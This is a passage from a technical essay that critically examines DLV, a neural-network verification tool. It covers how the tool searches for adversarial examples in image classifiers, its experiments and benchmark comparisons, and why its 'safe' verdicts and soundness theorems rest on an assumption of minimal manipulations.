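To choose which units to vary, DLV ranks a layer's units by how far their activations are from the layer's average, |a(p) − average|. It varies the units at the top of the ranking, up to a limit that the user sets. Suppose a layer has six units with activations 5, −3, 1, 0, 1 and 2. Their average is 1, so their distances from it are 4, 4, 0, 1, 0 and 1. With a limit of two, DLV varies the units with activations 5 and −3.

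Huang and colleagues reason that extreme activations represent more explicit knowledge about the picture, so changing them is more likely to change the label. They also tried choosing units by derivatives computed through several layers, but this worked less well in their experiments. That is a reason to choose units with extreme activations when looking for label changes, but it doesn't show that changing the other units would leave the label the same.

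The rule ignores the weights of the later layers, so it can leave out the unit that matters most. Suppose the label changes as soon as the third unit in the six-unit layer, now at 1, rises above 1.5. A single step of size 1 would then change the label. But the third unit is exactly at the average, so it ties for last in the ranking, and DLV would vary it only if the limit were at least five.

In each later layer, DLV picks one unit to vary for each unit it varied in the previous layer. It picks the most extreme of the units that the earlier one feeds. The number of varied units therefore never grows, although the effects of a change spread. For example, if the next layer has 32 pattern detectors that each look at three-by-three patches, one unit can feed 288 others, and DLV picks one of them.

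### Searching in groups of five

DLV next splits the selected dimensions into groups, which the paper calls *features*, and searches one group at a time while the other dimensions stay fixed. The image experiments used groups of five. With one step each way, a group has 3⁵ = 243 grid points, so 30 groups have 7,290 in all. (The number of different points is 7,261, because the search of each group after the first starts from a point already tested.) The saving depends heavily on the size of the groups:

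| Dimensions per group | Groups | Points per group | Points in all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 150 | 3 | 450 |
| 5 | 30 | 243 | 7,290 |
| 10 | 15 | 59,049 | 885,735 |
| 25 | 6 | 8.5 × 10¹¹ | 5.1 × 10¹² |
| 150 | 1 | 3.7 × 10⁷¹ | 3.7 × 10⁷¹ |

The first row corresponds to the simplified version by Liu and colleagues: without repeats, its 450 points are the 301 counted earlier.

Huang and colleagues justify the split by assuming that features are independent. For example, they think it reasonable to treat the shapes of a dog's eyes and ears as independent. They expect deeper layers to separate such features more clearly. If the assumption holds, DLV can change the features one by one, in any order.

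DLV's groups are probably not features in this sense. DLV forms them with the same rule it uses to select dimensions, by distance from the layer's average. That rule doesn't require the five units of a group to respond to the same part of the picture, let alone to an ear.

The search requires groups of features, such as eyes and ears, to vary independently. It also requires that if no change within either of two groups alters the label, then no combination of changes to both groups alters it. Even very simple classifiers violate this second condition.

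### A label change that needs two groups

Take two groups, each with a single unit to keep the example small. The units u and v both start at 0, and each can move one step of size 1 up or down. The network answers B if u − v exceeds 1.5, and A otherwise. These are the values of u − v on the grid:

| | v = −1 | v = 0 | v = +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u = −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| u = 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
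| u = +1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Only the point (+1, −1) is classified as B. If DLV searched each group from the original activation, it would test the middle row and the middle column, find only A, and miss the change. The network subtracts one unit from the other, so the units do not interact, but their effects add up and together cross a threshold that neither crosses alone.

DLV can find some changes of this kind because it carries changes over from one group to the next. In the paper's formula for a feature, the dimensions outside the group keep their values from the current activation, which may already include changes to earlier groups. Some of the reported adversarial examples confirm this, since they differ from the original in thousands of hidden values, far more than the five in one group.

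Formally, Huang and colleagues replace the search of the whole region with two checks. There must be no label change within any feature, and a set called acts(x, k), which contains one point from each feature, must consist entirely of points with the original label. Their definition of the set does not specify which point to take from each feature. In the example, the result depends on that choice:

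| Searched first | Value kept | New points tested | Finds B? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u | −1 | (−1, −1), (−1, +1) | No |
| u | 0 | (0, −1), (0, +1) | No |
| u | +1 | (+1, −1), (+1, +1) | Yes |
| v | −1 | (−1, −1), (+1, −1) | Yes |
| v | 0 | (−1, 0), (+1, 0) | No |
| v | +1 | (−1, +1), (+1, +1) | No |

A program that always keeps the higher value finds B if it searches u before v but not in the reverse order, so the order matters here, contrary to the assumption.

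A more sensible program would keep whichever value brings the network closest to changing its answer. Here that works in both orders: u = +1 raises u − v to 1, v = −1 does the same, and the next search finds B. But it fails if the units interact. Let the network instead compute the score

4 × max(0, u − v − 1) − max(0, u − v),

and again answer B above 1.5. The point (+1, −1) scores 4 − 2 = 2 and is still the only B on the grid. Now, however, moving just one of the units towards that point lowers the score from 0 to −1. The program therefore never keeps the value it needs, and misses B in either order.

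Larger groups make such a change harder to find. Suppose the label changes only when two groups of five each take one particular setting out of 243. The search tests all 243 settings of the later group, but it finds the change only if it has already kept the right setting for the earlier group. If it keeps settings at random, its chance of success is 1 in 243. If the change needs three groups, the chance is 1 in 59,049.

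A program could relax the independence assumption by searching every pair of groups jointly. With 30 groups, there are 435 pairs with 59,049 points each, or about 26 million points in total. Searching every set of three groups would involve about 58 billion points.

### One path or many

DLV offers two ways to order the groups. In a *single-path* search, it goes through them once in a fixed order. If it reaches the limit on dimensions without finding a label change, this counts as a failure to find an adversarial example in the paper's comparison with attack programs.

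In a *multi-path* search, DLV tries different orders. Thirty groups can follow one another in about 2.7 × 10³² orders, so DLV samples them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Kwiatkowska explained the method in the lecture for a later tool. The original image is the root of a tree, and each branch leads to an altered version. The program repeats four steps:

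1. Follow branches from the root according to the current search strategy.
2. Add a new altered image at the end of the path.
3. Make further changes from there until an adversarial example turns up or the time runs out.
4. Pass the result back up the path, so that later rounds favour branches that did well.

This directs the search towards promising combinations, and repeated rounds can find changes that a single path misses. But the search is guaranteed to converge only as the number of samples approaches infinity, so when it stops after an hour, it may have missed an adversarial example on a branch it never visited.

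Trying every combination of settings would cancel the saving. With 243 settings in each of 30 groups, there are 243³⁰ combinations, or 3¹⁵⁰, which is the size of the original grid. This is probably why Huang and colleagues say the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of features, although the computation for a single path grows only in proportion to that number. In their 2018 survey, they wrote that DLV uses single-path or multi-path search to "exhaustively explore a finite region". A single path searches each group exhaustively, with the other dimensions held at their current values, but it does not search the whole region exhaustively.

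### Approximate steps between layers

The remaining shortcut concerns the steps in successive layers. Theorem 3 requires a sequence of steps in the later layer to reproduce each step of the earlier one exactly. Huang and colleagues found that exact solutions easily led to spans so small that the search took too much computation.

For example, suppose a unit adds two inputs with weights 1 and 0.701, and each input can move by 1. The unit's value can then move up or down by 1, by 0.701, by their sum 1.701 or by their difference 0.299. An exact span must divide all four numbers, so it can be at most 0.001. At that span, the grid needs 3,403 values to cover this unit's range from −1.701 to 1.701. A group of five such units would have about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ grid points.

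Definition 9 in the paper relaxes the requirement with a precision ε, which the user sets. The sequence no longer has to end at the target. It is enough that the target lies in the box of the last step and that this step is no longer than ε:

φₖ(δ(b)) ∈ box(aⱼ₋₁, aⱼ) and distance(aⱼ₋₁, aⱼ) ≤ ε,

where b → δ(b) is the step in the earlier layer, aⱼ₋₁ and aⱼ are the ends of the last step in the later one, and the distance is Euclidean. The image experiments used ε = 1. A step that moves five units by s each has length s√5, so this precision allows a span of about 0.447. Nine values per unit then cover the range, and the group has 9⁵ = 59,049 points.

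The drawback is that DLV may never test the target itself. In the earlier example, the unit doubles its input, so a step from 3 to 4 becomes a move from 6 to 8. With a span of 0.8, the later layer's values are 6, 6.8, 7.6 and 8.4. The last step passes over 8 and is shorter than 1, so it meets the relaxed condition. If the network outputs B only for values between 7.9 and 8.1, it outputs A for all four values, although it outputs B for the earlier layer's grid point 4.

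Theorem 3 therefore fails for any ε large enough to let a step pass over its target. A search of the later layer can miss a label change that the earlier layer's grid contains. DLV searches the earlier layer first, so it would catch the change if it tested the point 4 there. But once DLV splits the dimensions into groups, it leaves almost all of the earlier grid untested, and the relaxed condition guarantees nothing about the untested points. A smaller ε reduces the problem but makes the steps smaller again.

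### The released code

Users control most of these shortcuts directly through the tool's parameters, which include the starting layer, the maximum number of dimensions, the span and number of steps, the precision, the size of the groups and the type of search. In *DLV (Deep Learning Verification)*, the page that accompanies the released code, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues direct users to set the parameters in a configuration file. The page covers installation and basic use and refers to a manual for further details, but it does not explain which point the search keeps from each group. The same developers' GitHub account also hosts VeriDeep's *DLV-LTL*, a separate package described as "DLV implemented with Monte-Carlo Tree Search".

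The main package needs Python 2.7 and version 1.2.2 of Keras, a library for building neural networks. Huang and colleagues warn that DLV does not work well with Keras 2 because it orders image dimensions differently. Python 2.7 lost support in 2020, so anyone repeating the experiments has to recreate an old software environment.

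## What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested DLV on four image classifiers, on a MacBook Pro with a 2.7 GHz Intel Core i5 and 8 GB of memory. Most of their results are adversarial examples. They report only a few "safe" verdicts and checked none with an exact method.

### Four image classifiers

The smallest network classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The second classifies colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, such as cars, birds and frogs. The third recognises 43 kinds of road sign in pictures of the same size from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). The fourth, a 16-layer network called VGG16 from the 2014 ImageNet competition, sorts photographs of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 classes.

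All four used a span of 1.0 with one step each way, groups of five units, and a precision of 1.0. They differed only in the starting layer and the maximum number of units to vary. The last column of the table gives the maximum number of grid points that one pass through all the groups can test in the starting layer.

| Images | Parameters in the network | Starting layer | Units varied, at most | Grid points in one pass |
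| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 600,810 | First | 150 of 21,632 | 7,290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,250,858 | First | 500 | 24,300 |
| GTSRB | Not stated | First | 1,000 | 48,600 |
| ImageNet (VGG16) | 138,357,544 | Second | 20,000 of 3,211,264 | 972,000 |

A span of 1.0 can be a large step. A first-layer unit in the MNIST network computes a weighted sum of nine pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. If its weights were all 0.2 or −0.2, the pixels would have to change by a total of 5 to move the unit's value by 1. Neighbouring grid points can therefore correspond to visibly different pictures.

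The MNIST network, which classifies handwritten digits, labels more than 99% of test images correctly and took half an hour to train. For most digits, DLV needed at most 100 changes to first-layer values to get a different label, and for some it needed fewer than 30. Finding an adversarial example took up to several minutes.

Huang and colleagues also ran DLV with a limit of 40 changes, and it checked every layer through to the output and returned "safe" at each one. This is their only report of a complete layer-by-layer verification of an image classifier. They don't say how many digits these runs covered, but presumably only some, since others changed label after fewer than 30 changes. Forty units make eight groups, so a single pass in the first layer tests at most 1,944 of the grid's 1.2 × 10¹⁹ points.

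**Small photographs.** For one CIFAR-10 picture, Huang and colleagues raised the limit from 25 units to 145 in steps of 20. DLV found no label change in the first layer with up to 125 units, but with 145 the network labelled the picture a truck. A user who stopped at 125 would have received a "safe" verdict for that layer, with no indication that 20 more units would reverse it.

With 500 units, finding an adversarial example took between a few seconds and 20 minutes per picture. In some of the examples, the network labels a car as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane or a horse. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a person can see the alterations, which partly confirms Kuper's suspicion. The pictures still count as adversarial examples if a person would still call them cars, but the paper reports no test in which people labelled them.

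**Road signs.** DLV used the multi-path search on the GTSRB network. The network classified one image as a stop sign with confidence 1.0. In about 20 minutes, DLV found an altered version that the network classified as a 30 speed limit with confidence 0.79. In another search, which took only seconds, DLV altered an 80 speed limit sign so that the network classified it as a 30 with confidence 0.99. Measured by L1 distance, this change was less than a tenth as large as the change to the stop sign.

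Huang and colleagues describe two large photographs of street signs that they tested on VGG16. For one, DLV changed 6,346 values in the second layer, about 0.2% of the layer, and the network then labelled the sign a bird house. For the other, DLV found no label change with up to 20,000 values changed. They call this picture safe for that number of changes, but in the caption they write only that DLV "cannot find an adversarial example". The more cautious wording is justified, because one pass tests at most 972,000 of the roughly 10⁹⁵⁴² points in the full grid.

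Some of the other label changes in VGG16 are much weaker evidence of a fault than the change from a sign to a bird house. In one, a great Pyrenees became a kuvasz, and in another, a boxer became a Rhodesian ridgeback. The great Pyrenees and the kuvasz are both large white dogs, and many people would struggle to tell them apart even in an unaltered photograph.

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, cites DLV's tests on VGG16, a network with over a hundred million parameters, as evidence that the algorithm scales. The tests show that DLV can find adversarial examples in a network of that size. But the number of parameters mainly affects how long each test takes, while the number of tests needed for verification depends on how many units DLV varies together. Huang and colleagues write that verification has "prohibitive complexity for larger images",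 and they give no running times for VGG16.

### Against two attack programs

Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with two methods that search for adversarial examples without offering a guarantee. One was the fast gradient sign method, which they ran with several values of its step size ε. The other was Papernot and colleagues' *Jacobian saliency map* method. It calculates how much changing each pixel would move the network's output towards a chosen wrong label, changes one or two of the most promising pixels, and repeats this until the label changes. The setting θ controls how much it changes a pixel.

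The test used 500 randomly chosen MNIST images. DLV searched a single path from the first hidden layer, with a limit of 75, 150 or 450 units. The distances are averages over the successful cases only.

| Method | Setting | Success rate | Average L1 | Average L2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign | ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Fast gradient sign | ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
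| Fast gradient sign | ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| DLV | 75 units | 52.3% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| DLV | 150 units | 79% | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| DLV | 450 units | 98% | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Saliency map | θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Saliency map | θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The saliency map method did best, succeeding about as often as DLV with 450 units but with less than half DLV's average distance by either measure. DLV needed smaller changes than the fast gradient sign method when both succeeded on nearly all the images. DLV took one to two minutes per image. The saliency map method took about ten, but it worked through ten possible labels, so Huang and colleagues consider the two similar in speed. The fast gradient sign method was the quickest.

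The distances are evidently averages per pixel, not the totals defined earlier. If the fast gradient sign method moved all 784 pixels by 0.4, the total L1 distance would be about 314, but the table gives 0.25. An average below 0.4 is plausible because a pixel that is already black cannot get darker.

On this reading, the two columns together imply that the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.4 changes about 490 pixels by 0.4 each, which resembles a haze over the whole picture. DLV with 450 units changes roughly 90 pixels, but by about 0.8 each, which is enough to turn black into light grey and resembles a scattering of bright or dark spots. The fast gradient sign method would therefore have done better than DLV on maximum distance, which the paper doesn't report.

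The success rates also show that an image can have an adversarial example even when DLV finds none. With the 150-unit limit used in the main MNIST experiment, DLV found nothing for 105 of the 500 images (21%). The saliency map method failed on only about five, so at least 100 images had an adversarial example that DLV missed. This doesn't contradict DLV's guarantee, because those examples may have been outside the region it searched. But DLV's failure would have misled a user who wanted to know whether a small change to the picture could alter the label.

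A separate test on a single picture of a seven suggests that a multi-path search can do better. The fast gradient sign method did not change the label until ε reached 0.4, when it became nine. The saliency map method changed the label to three at an L2 distance of 0.17. DLV, searching many paths directly on the pixels, also changed it to three, at a distance of 0.14. If each pixel changed by the full range, these distances would correspond to about 23 and 15 pixels. Huang and colleagues note that DLV may take longer than the saliency map method in this mode. One picture is too few to show which method usually finds the smaller change.

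### DLV as a baseline

Later papers compared newer tools with DLV. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, compared it with five other tools on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. They counted the pixels each tool changed (the L0 distance) and allowed ten minutes per image.

One of the tools was their own, DeepGame. Another was an attack by Carlini and Wagner that treats the search as an optimisation problem. SafeCV came from *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017), and L0-TRE came from *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018). The last was the saliency map method.

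| Tool | MNIST: pixels changed | MNIST: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepGame | 6.1 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 7.1 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 15.6 |
| L0-TRE | 10.9 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| DLV | 13.0 | 180.8 | 3.5 | 157.7 |
| SafeCV | 28.0 | 12.4 | 9.2 | 26.3 |
| Saliency map | 33.9 | 3.2 | 19.6 | 0.8 |

DLV found fairly small changes, and on CIFAR-10 they were as small as those found by Carlini and Wagner's attack. But it was the slowest tool, taking more than ten times as long as the next slowest on MNIST and six times as long on CIFAR-10. The table doesn't show how often each tool failed to find anything.

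The settings differed greatly from those in the original paper. Wu and colleagues ran DLV in a Monte Carlo mode with 150 one-dimensional features and set both the first and the last layer to −1, which apparently made it work on the image itself. If so, the comparison left out DLV's most distinctive part, the search through hidden layers. They also limited the Monte Carlo search to 120 seconds, but the average run took longer than that on both sets of images, so the limit can't have covered everything DLV did.

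These settings may also explain why DLV changed far fewer pixels than the saliency map method in this comparison, after doing worse in 2017. The 2017 comparison used a single path through hidden units, and this one used many. Wu and colleagues also ran the saliency map method towards every wrong label, including those that are hard to reach. If they averaged over all of these labels, the method's pixel count would be higher than for an attack that can use whichever wrong label is easiest to reach.

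Ruan, Wu and colleagues report that L0-TRE was 1,050 times as fast as DLV on 1,000 MNIST images. This figure probably comes from the same measurements as the table above, since the times there give almost the same ratio. The ratios for the saliency map method and for Carlini and Wagner's attack also match.

All such rankings call for caution, because SafeCV's results differed between papers. Wicker and colleagues reported that SafeCV changed 14.1 pixels on average on MNIST, within a minute per image, while Wu and colleagues measured 28.0. The network and the settings evidently matter as much as the tool. Wicker and colleagues used networks with the same number of parameters as DLV's MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which would have allowed a direct comparison, but they did not run DLV on them. Huang and Kwiatkowska, who helped create DLV, co-wrote all three papers, so none of these comparisons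 came from an outside group.

### The unchecked "safe" verdicts

The later comparisons measured only how well DLV finds adversarial examples. A single label change inside a region that DLV declared "safe" would refute that verdict, so the verdict needs a different test. An exact check was not feasible for these image classifiers in 2017. According to Huang and colleagues, the exact solver Reluplex had so far handled networks with 300 ReLU units, and their MNIST network has about 2,000 times as many. They could have run an attack restricted to the "safe" region, but they report no such test.

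Comparisons between verifiers didn't fill the gap either. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) compared their new verifier with Reluplex and four others. They left out DLV and SafeCV, arguing that tools based on exhaustive search express their guarantees differently. Liu and colleagues included DLV in a benchmark group with three other verifiers, but they used their own simplified version, which doesn't use an SMT solver. They also wrote their programs to be readable rather than fast. The speed and verdicts of their version are therefore weak evidence of how the original performs.

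Verification tools have since advanced a great deal. Duong and colleagues note in a paper on their own verifier, NeuralSAT, that the verifier αβ-CROWN won the field's yearly competition from 2021 through 2024. Vanderbilt University's *NNV Design Studio* lists robustness verification of VGG16 as a feature of the university's tool NNV.

Such tools could probably settle at least the smaller cases that DLV judged. For a digit, DLV searched a box in the first hidden layer, where 40 units could each move by up to 1 in either direction and the rest were fixed. A verifier could treat the remaining layers as a separate network and this box as its set of inputs. A proof that the label never changes would confirm DLV's verdict for that layer at every point in the box, including those between the grid points. If the verifier found a counterexample, it would still be necessary to check whether any image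 produces it.

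## What the promise to find every adversarial example amounts to

Without an independent check of DLV's "safe" verdicts, trust in them depends on two theorems in the 2017 paper. The theorems connect general safety, which users care about, with safety with respect to manipulations, which DLV checks. Theorem 1 holds for steps of any size. The promise to find every adversarial example depends on Theorem 2, which needs an assumption about the space between the grid points.

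### Two theorems about one region

Theorem 1 leads from the region to the grid:

N, ηₖ ⊨ x implies N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x for any set of manipulations Δₖ.

Huang and colleagues print it without a proof, but a short one is enough. Every point on a ladder lies in the region, so if the whole region has one label, no ladder can contain a label change. ("Any set" has to mean any set whose boxes cover the region, because the definition of safety with respect to manipulations requires this. A gradient attack's single chain would fail the definition even on a network that gives every input the same label.)

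A single label change on a ladder therefore disproves general safety, so DLV's counterexamples are valid however coarse the grid.

Theorem 2 leads from the grid to the region:

N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x implies N, ηₖ ⊨ x if the manipulations in Δₖ are minimal.

Definition 3 in the paper gives the exact meaning of "minimal". A manipulation δ at an activation b is minimal if there is no way to split it into a finer manipulation from b to some activation e, and another from e to δ(b), such that

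label(e) ≠ label(b) and label(e) ≠ label(δ(b)).

"Finer" means that the box of the shorter step lies inside the box of δ, and so does the point e. A minimal step may still change the label. If b has label A and δ(b) has label B, the points in the box of δ may have A or B in any arrangement, but none may have a third label. If b and δ(b) both have label A, every point in the box must have it too.

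The proof of Theorem 2 has four steps. Suppose the search has found no label change, and let e be any activation in the region.

1. The ladders cover the region, so e lies in box(b, δ(b)) for some point b on a ladder and some valid manipulation δ.
2. The set of ladders is complete, so δ(b) lies on a ladder too.
3. All ladders start at the given activation a and none has a label change, so b and δ(b) both have a's label.
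4. Because δ is minimal, e cannot have a label that differs from both ends. It therefore has a's label.

### How much the assumption contains

The fourth step of the proof handles the points that DLV doesn't test by assuming that all steps are minimal. Once the search has found a's label at both ends of every step, this assumption means that no point in any box has another label. Since the boxes cover the region, the assumption then implies general safety. Conversely, if a region has only one label, every step inside it is minimal. Minimality and general safety are therefore equivalent for a region that has passed the search.

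Minimality alone doesn't make a region safe, so the theorem does have content. A minimal step can lead from label A to label B, and the search rules this out. But the search checks only the labels of the grid points. Theorem 2 is useful only to someone who can establish minimality without examining the labels inside the boxes. This is possible if no points lie between neighboring grid points, or if a limit on how fast the network's output can change rules out a label change between them. Later tools relied on such limits.

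Definition 3 also leaves open which manipulations may split a step. If only DLV's own manipulations counted, a step along a single dimension would always be minimal, because DLV has no shorter step to split it with. Theorem 2 would then be false, as the next example confirms. For the theorem to hold, the definition must include every possible manipulation, even those DLV never makes.

Huang and colleagues concede that "computing minimal manipulations is not practical". They propose repeating the search with finer and finer manipulations, and note that in a discrete space this process ends at the unit step. In a continuous space it can continue indefinitely, and a round that finds nothing doesn't rule out adversarial examples that a finer search would find.

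### A label change between grid points

A network with one input and three ReLU units is enough to produce a false "safe" verdict. Let

f(x) = max(0, x − 0.4) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.6),

and let the label be B where f exceeds 0.05, and A elsewhere. The function is 0 up to x = 0.4, rises to 0.1 at x = 0.5, falls back to 0 at x = 0.6 and stays there. The inputs between 0.45 and 0.55 get B.

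If the given input is 0, with a span of 1 and one step each way, the region runs from −1 to 1. The network assigns A to the grid points −1, 0 and 1, so it is safe with respect to these manipulations, although it isn't safe over the whole region. Theorem 2 doesn't apply, because the step from 0 to 1 passes over 0.5 and so isn't minimal.

Finer steps over the same region do not improve the verdict steadily:

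| Span | Grid points nearest to 0.5 | f at these points | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | No change found |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | B found |
| 1/3 | 0.333 and 0.667 | 0 | No change found |
| 1/5 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 | No change found |
| 1/9 | 0.444 and 0.556 | 0.044 | No change found |
| 1/11 | 0.455 and 0.545 | 0.055 | B found |

A user who halved the span would find B at once, but one who kept dividing it by three would get a "safe" result at spans of 1, 1/3 and 1/9, and find B only at 1/27. Any span below 0.1 is certain to find B because the B interval is 0.1 wide, but the user doesn't know this width in advance. If the threshold were 0.0999 instead of 0.05, the interval would be only 0.0002 wide.

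The same construction works against any fixed list of test points. Three ReLU units can place a bump between two neighbouring points on the list. The resulting network gives the same label at every tested point as a network that always outputs A, but only the network that always outputs A is safe. A program that only checks labels at finitely many points therefore cannot tell the two networks apart.

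DLV does use the network's weights when it links one layer to the next, but this need not help. The three hidden units are all 0 at x = 0, and have the values 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 at x = 1. If the latter three values are the spans in the hidden layer, with one step each way, the resulting region contains the activations of all inputs from −1 to 1, and the steps satisfy the relaxed linking condition at ε = 1, the precision used in the image experiments.

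This hidden grid has 27 points, but inputs produce only (0, 0, 0) and, at x = 1, (0.6, 0.5, 0.4). Both get A, and DLV discards the other 25. In the output layer, f never exceeds 0.1, so on a grid with a span of 1 the only grid value that an input produces is 0, which also gets A. DLV's procedure can therefore return "safe" at every layer for a network that assigns B to a twentieth of the region. This result doesn't depend on splitting the units into groups, because one group can hold all three.

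### The defence from discrete pixels

Huang and colleagues answer examples of this kind by writing that minimality "holds in discretised settings". Digital images are such a setting, because each 8-bit pixel has only 256 levels.

For 8-bit images, Theorem 2 gives a real guarantee when the search runs at the input layer in steps of one level, because such steps skip none of these images and are therefore minimal for them. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.0039 apart, so 26 of the 256 levels fall between 0.45 and 0.55, and the search tests them all. If a network gave B only to values between levels 127 and 128, no stored picture could have such a pixel, so the "safe" verdict would be correct for stored pictures.

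Such a search soon takes too long to run. If ten pixels can each take any of 256 levels, there are 256¹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, possible images, and testing them at a billion per second would take 38 million years. If each pixel may change by at most one level up or down, ten pixels are easy to search, but 40 would take about 385 years, and an image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. The paper calls exploration in unit steps "exhaustive, albeit impractical".

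The experiments used a far larger span, 1.0. For a pixel scaled between 0 and 1, a step of that size goes from black to white and skips the 254 levels in between. Varying five pixels over this range gives about 1.1 trillion possible images, of which DLV would check the 32 where each of the five pixels is either black or white.

Most of the image experiments changed hidden values instead of changing pixels directly, and hidden values have no comparable grid. A first-layer unit in the network for handwritten digits combines nine pixels, which can form about 4.7 × 10²¹ different patches. With typical weights, nearly every patch gives a different weighted sum, so the possible values are unevenly spaced and extremely close together.

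A computer does round these sums, so the hidden layers also have a smallest possible step. But the common 32-bit floating-point format, which stores a number to about seven significant digits, has about 8.4 million values between 1 and 2, and a DLV step from 1 to 2 skips millions of them. If five units all move from 1 to 2, the box contains about 4 × 10³⁴ combinations of values that the format can store.

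Searching hidden layers can also cause the opposite mistake, reporting an adversarial example that isn't one. When Z3 works back from a hidden activation to an image, it may produce pixel values between two levels. Saving the image rounds these values, so if the network gives the wrong label only between levels, it will classify the saved image correctly. This is probably rare among DLV's reported examples, because many of them change pixels by large amounts.

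### Real numbers and machine arithmetic

Rounding is also a problem for exact proofs. Manufacturers often *quantise* a network for small devices, replacing its weights and activations with whole numbers only a few bits long. A proof that assumes the original network computes with real numbers may not hold for the quantised one.

Suppose that a network has two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, x − 0.04), and answers B if their difference exceeds 0.05 and A otherwise. Over the real numbers, the difference is never more than 0.04, so every input gets A, and an exact verifier can prove it. Now suppose that the device rounds each hidden value to the nearest tenth so that it can store the value as a whole number of tenths. For x = 0.27, the hidden values 0.27 and 0.23 become 0.3 and 0.2. Their difference is 0.1, so the device answers B. The proof is still correct, but it covers the network over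 the real numbers rather than the rounded version that the device runs.

Ordinary floating-point networks have a milder form of the same problem. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 verification methods, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out that floating-point arithmetic doesn't obey all the usual laws. In the 32-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. A verifier that ignores this kind of rounding can miss violations, and Meng and colleagues cite only three papers that account for it.

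*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats the difference between a theoretical network and its deployed version as something an attacker can exploit. It compares a theoretical network with three deployments, including one in an adversarial environment where the network predicts a different class. Unlike an earlier attack, these constructions don't require the deployed network and the verifier to use different numerical precision.

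DLV has the advantage of finding a grid point's label by running the trained network, so the label includes the effects of rounding, at least on the same software and hardware. A verifier that translates the whole network into formulas over the real numbers also covers the points between grid points, but it checks an idealised network without rounding.

The defence that pixels are discrete would also suit a quantised network better than the networks Huang and colleagues tested. If every activation has at most 256 levels, every layer has a usable unit step. The number of combinations would still be too large to search for more than a handful of units.

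### Sound, complete or neither

Published descriptions of DLV appear to contradict one another because they swap the words "sound" and "complete". Huang and colleagues say their layer-by-layer analysis is sound, and complete if the manipulations are minimal. Liu and colleagues say the original DLV is always complete, and sound if its search tree is minimal.

The likely reason is that the DLV paper treats verification as a search for adversarial examples. A search is sound if everything it finds is real, and complete if it misses nothing. The paper doesn't define either word, but this reading fits its theorems: Theorem 1 ensures that a label change on a ladder is real, and Theorem 2 that the search misses none if the steps are minimal. For a verifier, the usual terms refer to its verdicts instead:

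| Verdict | Fact | Mistake | A verifier that never makes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Safe" | The region contains a mislabelled input | Missed violation | is sound |
| "Unsafe" | The region contains no mislabelled input | False alarm | is complete, if it also always reaches a verdict |

On this reading, Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues agree about the facts. DLV can miss an adversarial example unless its steps are minimal. If an attack program misses one, its failure doesn't establish whether the network is safe, but DLV can finish its search and wrongly report that the network is safe. This makes DLV unsound in the usual sense.

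Meng and colleagues use the terms as in the table but are harsher. They say that discretisation, for which DLV is their example, comes without "a guarantee of completeness" and that a guarantee of soundness is "challenging". They rightly doubt soundness, explaining that a grid can miss violations unless it is fine enough to capture the key points of the output, and that success also depends on whether the layers' computations are convex.

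Liu and colleagues' claim that DLV is not complete is harder to justify. Their only reason is that it may miss violations, which by their own definition is a failure of soundness. A better reason, which they don't mention, is that DLV can report an image far from the original when the user has set no input region. Such an image may not be evidence against the network's robustness near the original. Their formulation avoids this problem because it always includes an input region. Even then, a run that exceeds its time limit ends without a verdict.

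In their survey, Huang and colleagues repeat that DLV "*guarantees* a misclassification being found if it exists". They then add that later work showed how to ensure minimality with a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. They thereby concede that the guarantee needs something the original method didn't supply.

Their table of methods also gives DLV a weaker guarantee than the sentence does. It lists DLV under converging bounds rather than deterministic guarantees, the group for methods that determine exactly whether a property holds. The placement is odd because DLV computes no upper or lower bound that could converge. But it fits in one respect, because DLV's results approach a guarantee only as the steps shrink.

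*No Soundness in the Real World* calls soundness and completeness the most important way to classify verifiers from a safety perspective. For other classifications, it refers to surveys by Liu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, among others. One of these two surveys states DLV's guarantee without qualification, while the other attaches conditions.

The more careful promise in the DLV paper's abstract covers "the given region and family of manipulations", which can mean two things. If it means only the points that the manipulations reach, the promise is to test a finite list of points, and a full search fulfils it with steps of any size. If it means the whole region, fulfilling the promise depends on minimality. The image experiments didn't fulfil even the weaker promise, because DLV searched the units in small groups and left most of the grid untested.

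### A version of DLV that is sound

The simplified version by Liu and colleagues, which relies on bounds for its "safe" verdicts, works as follows:

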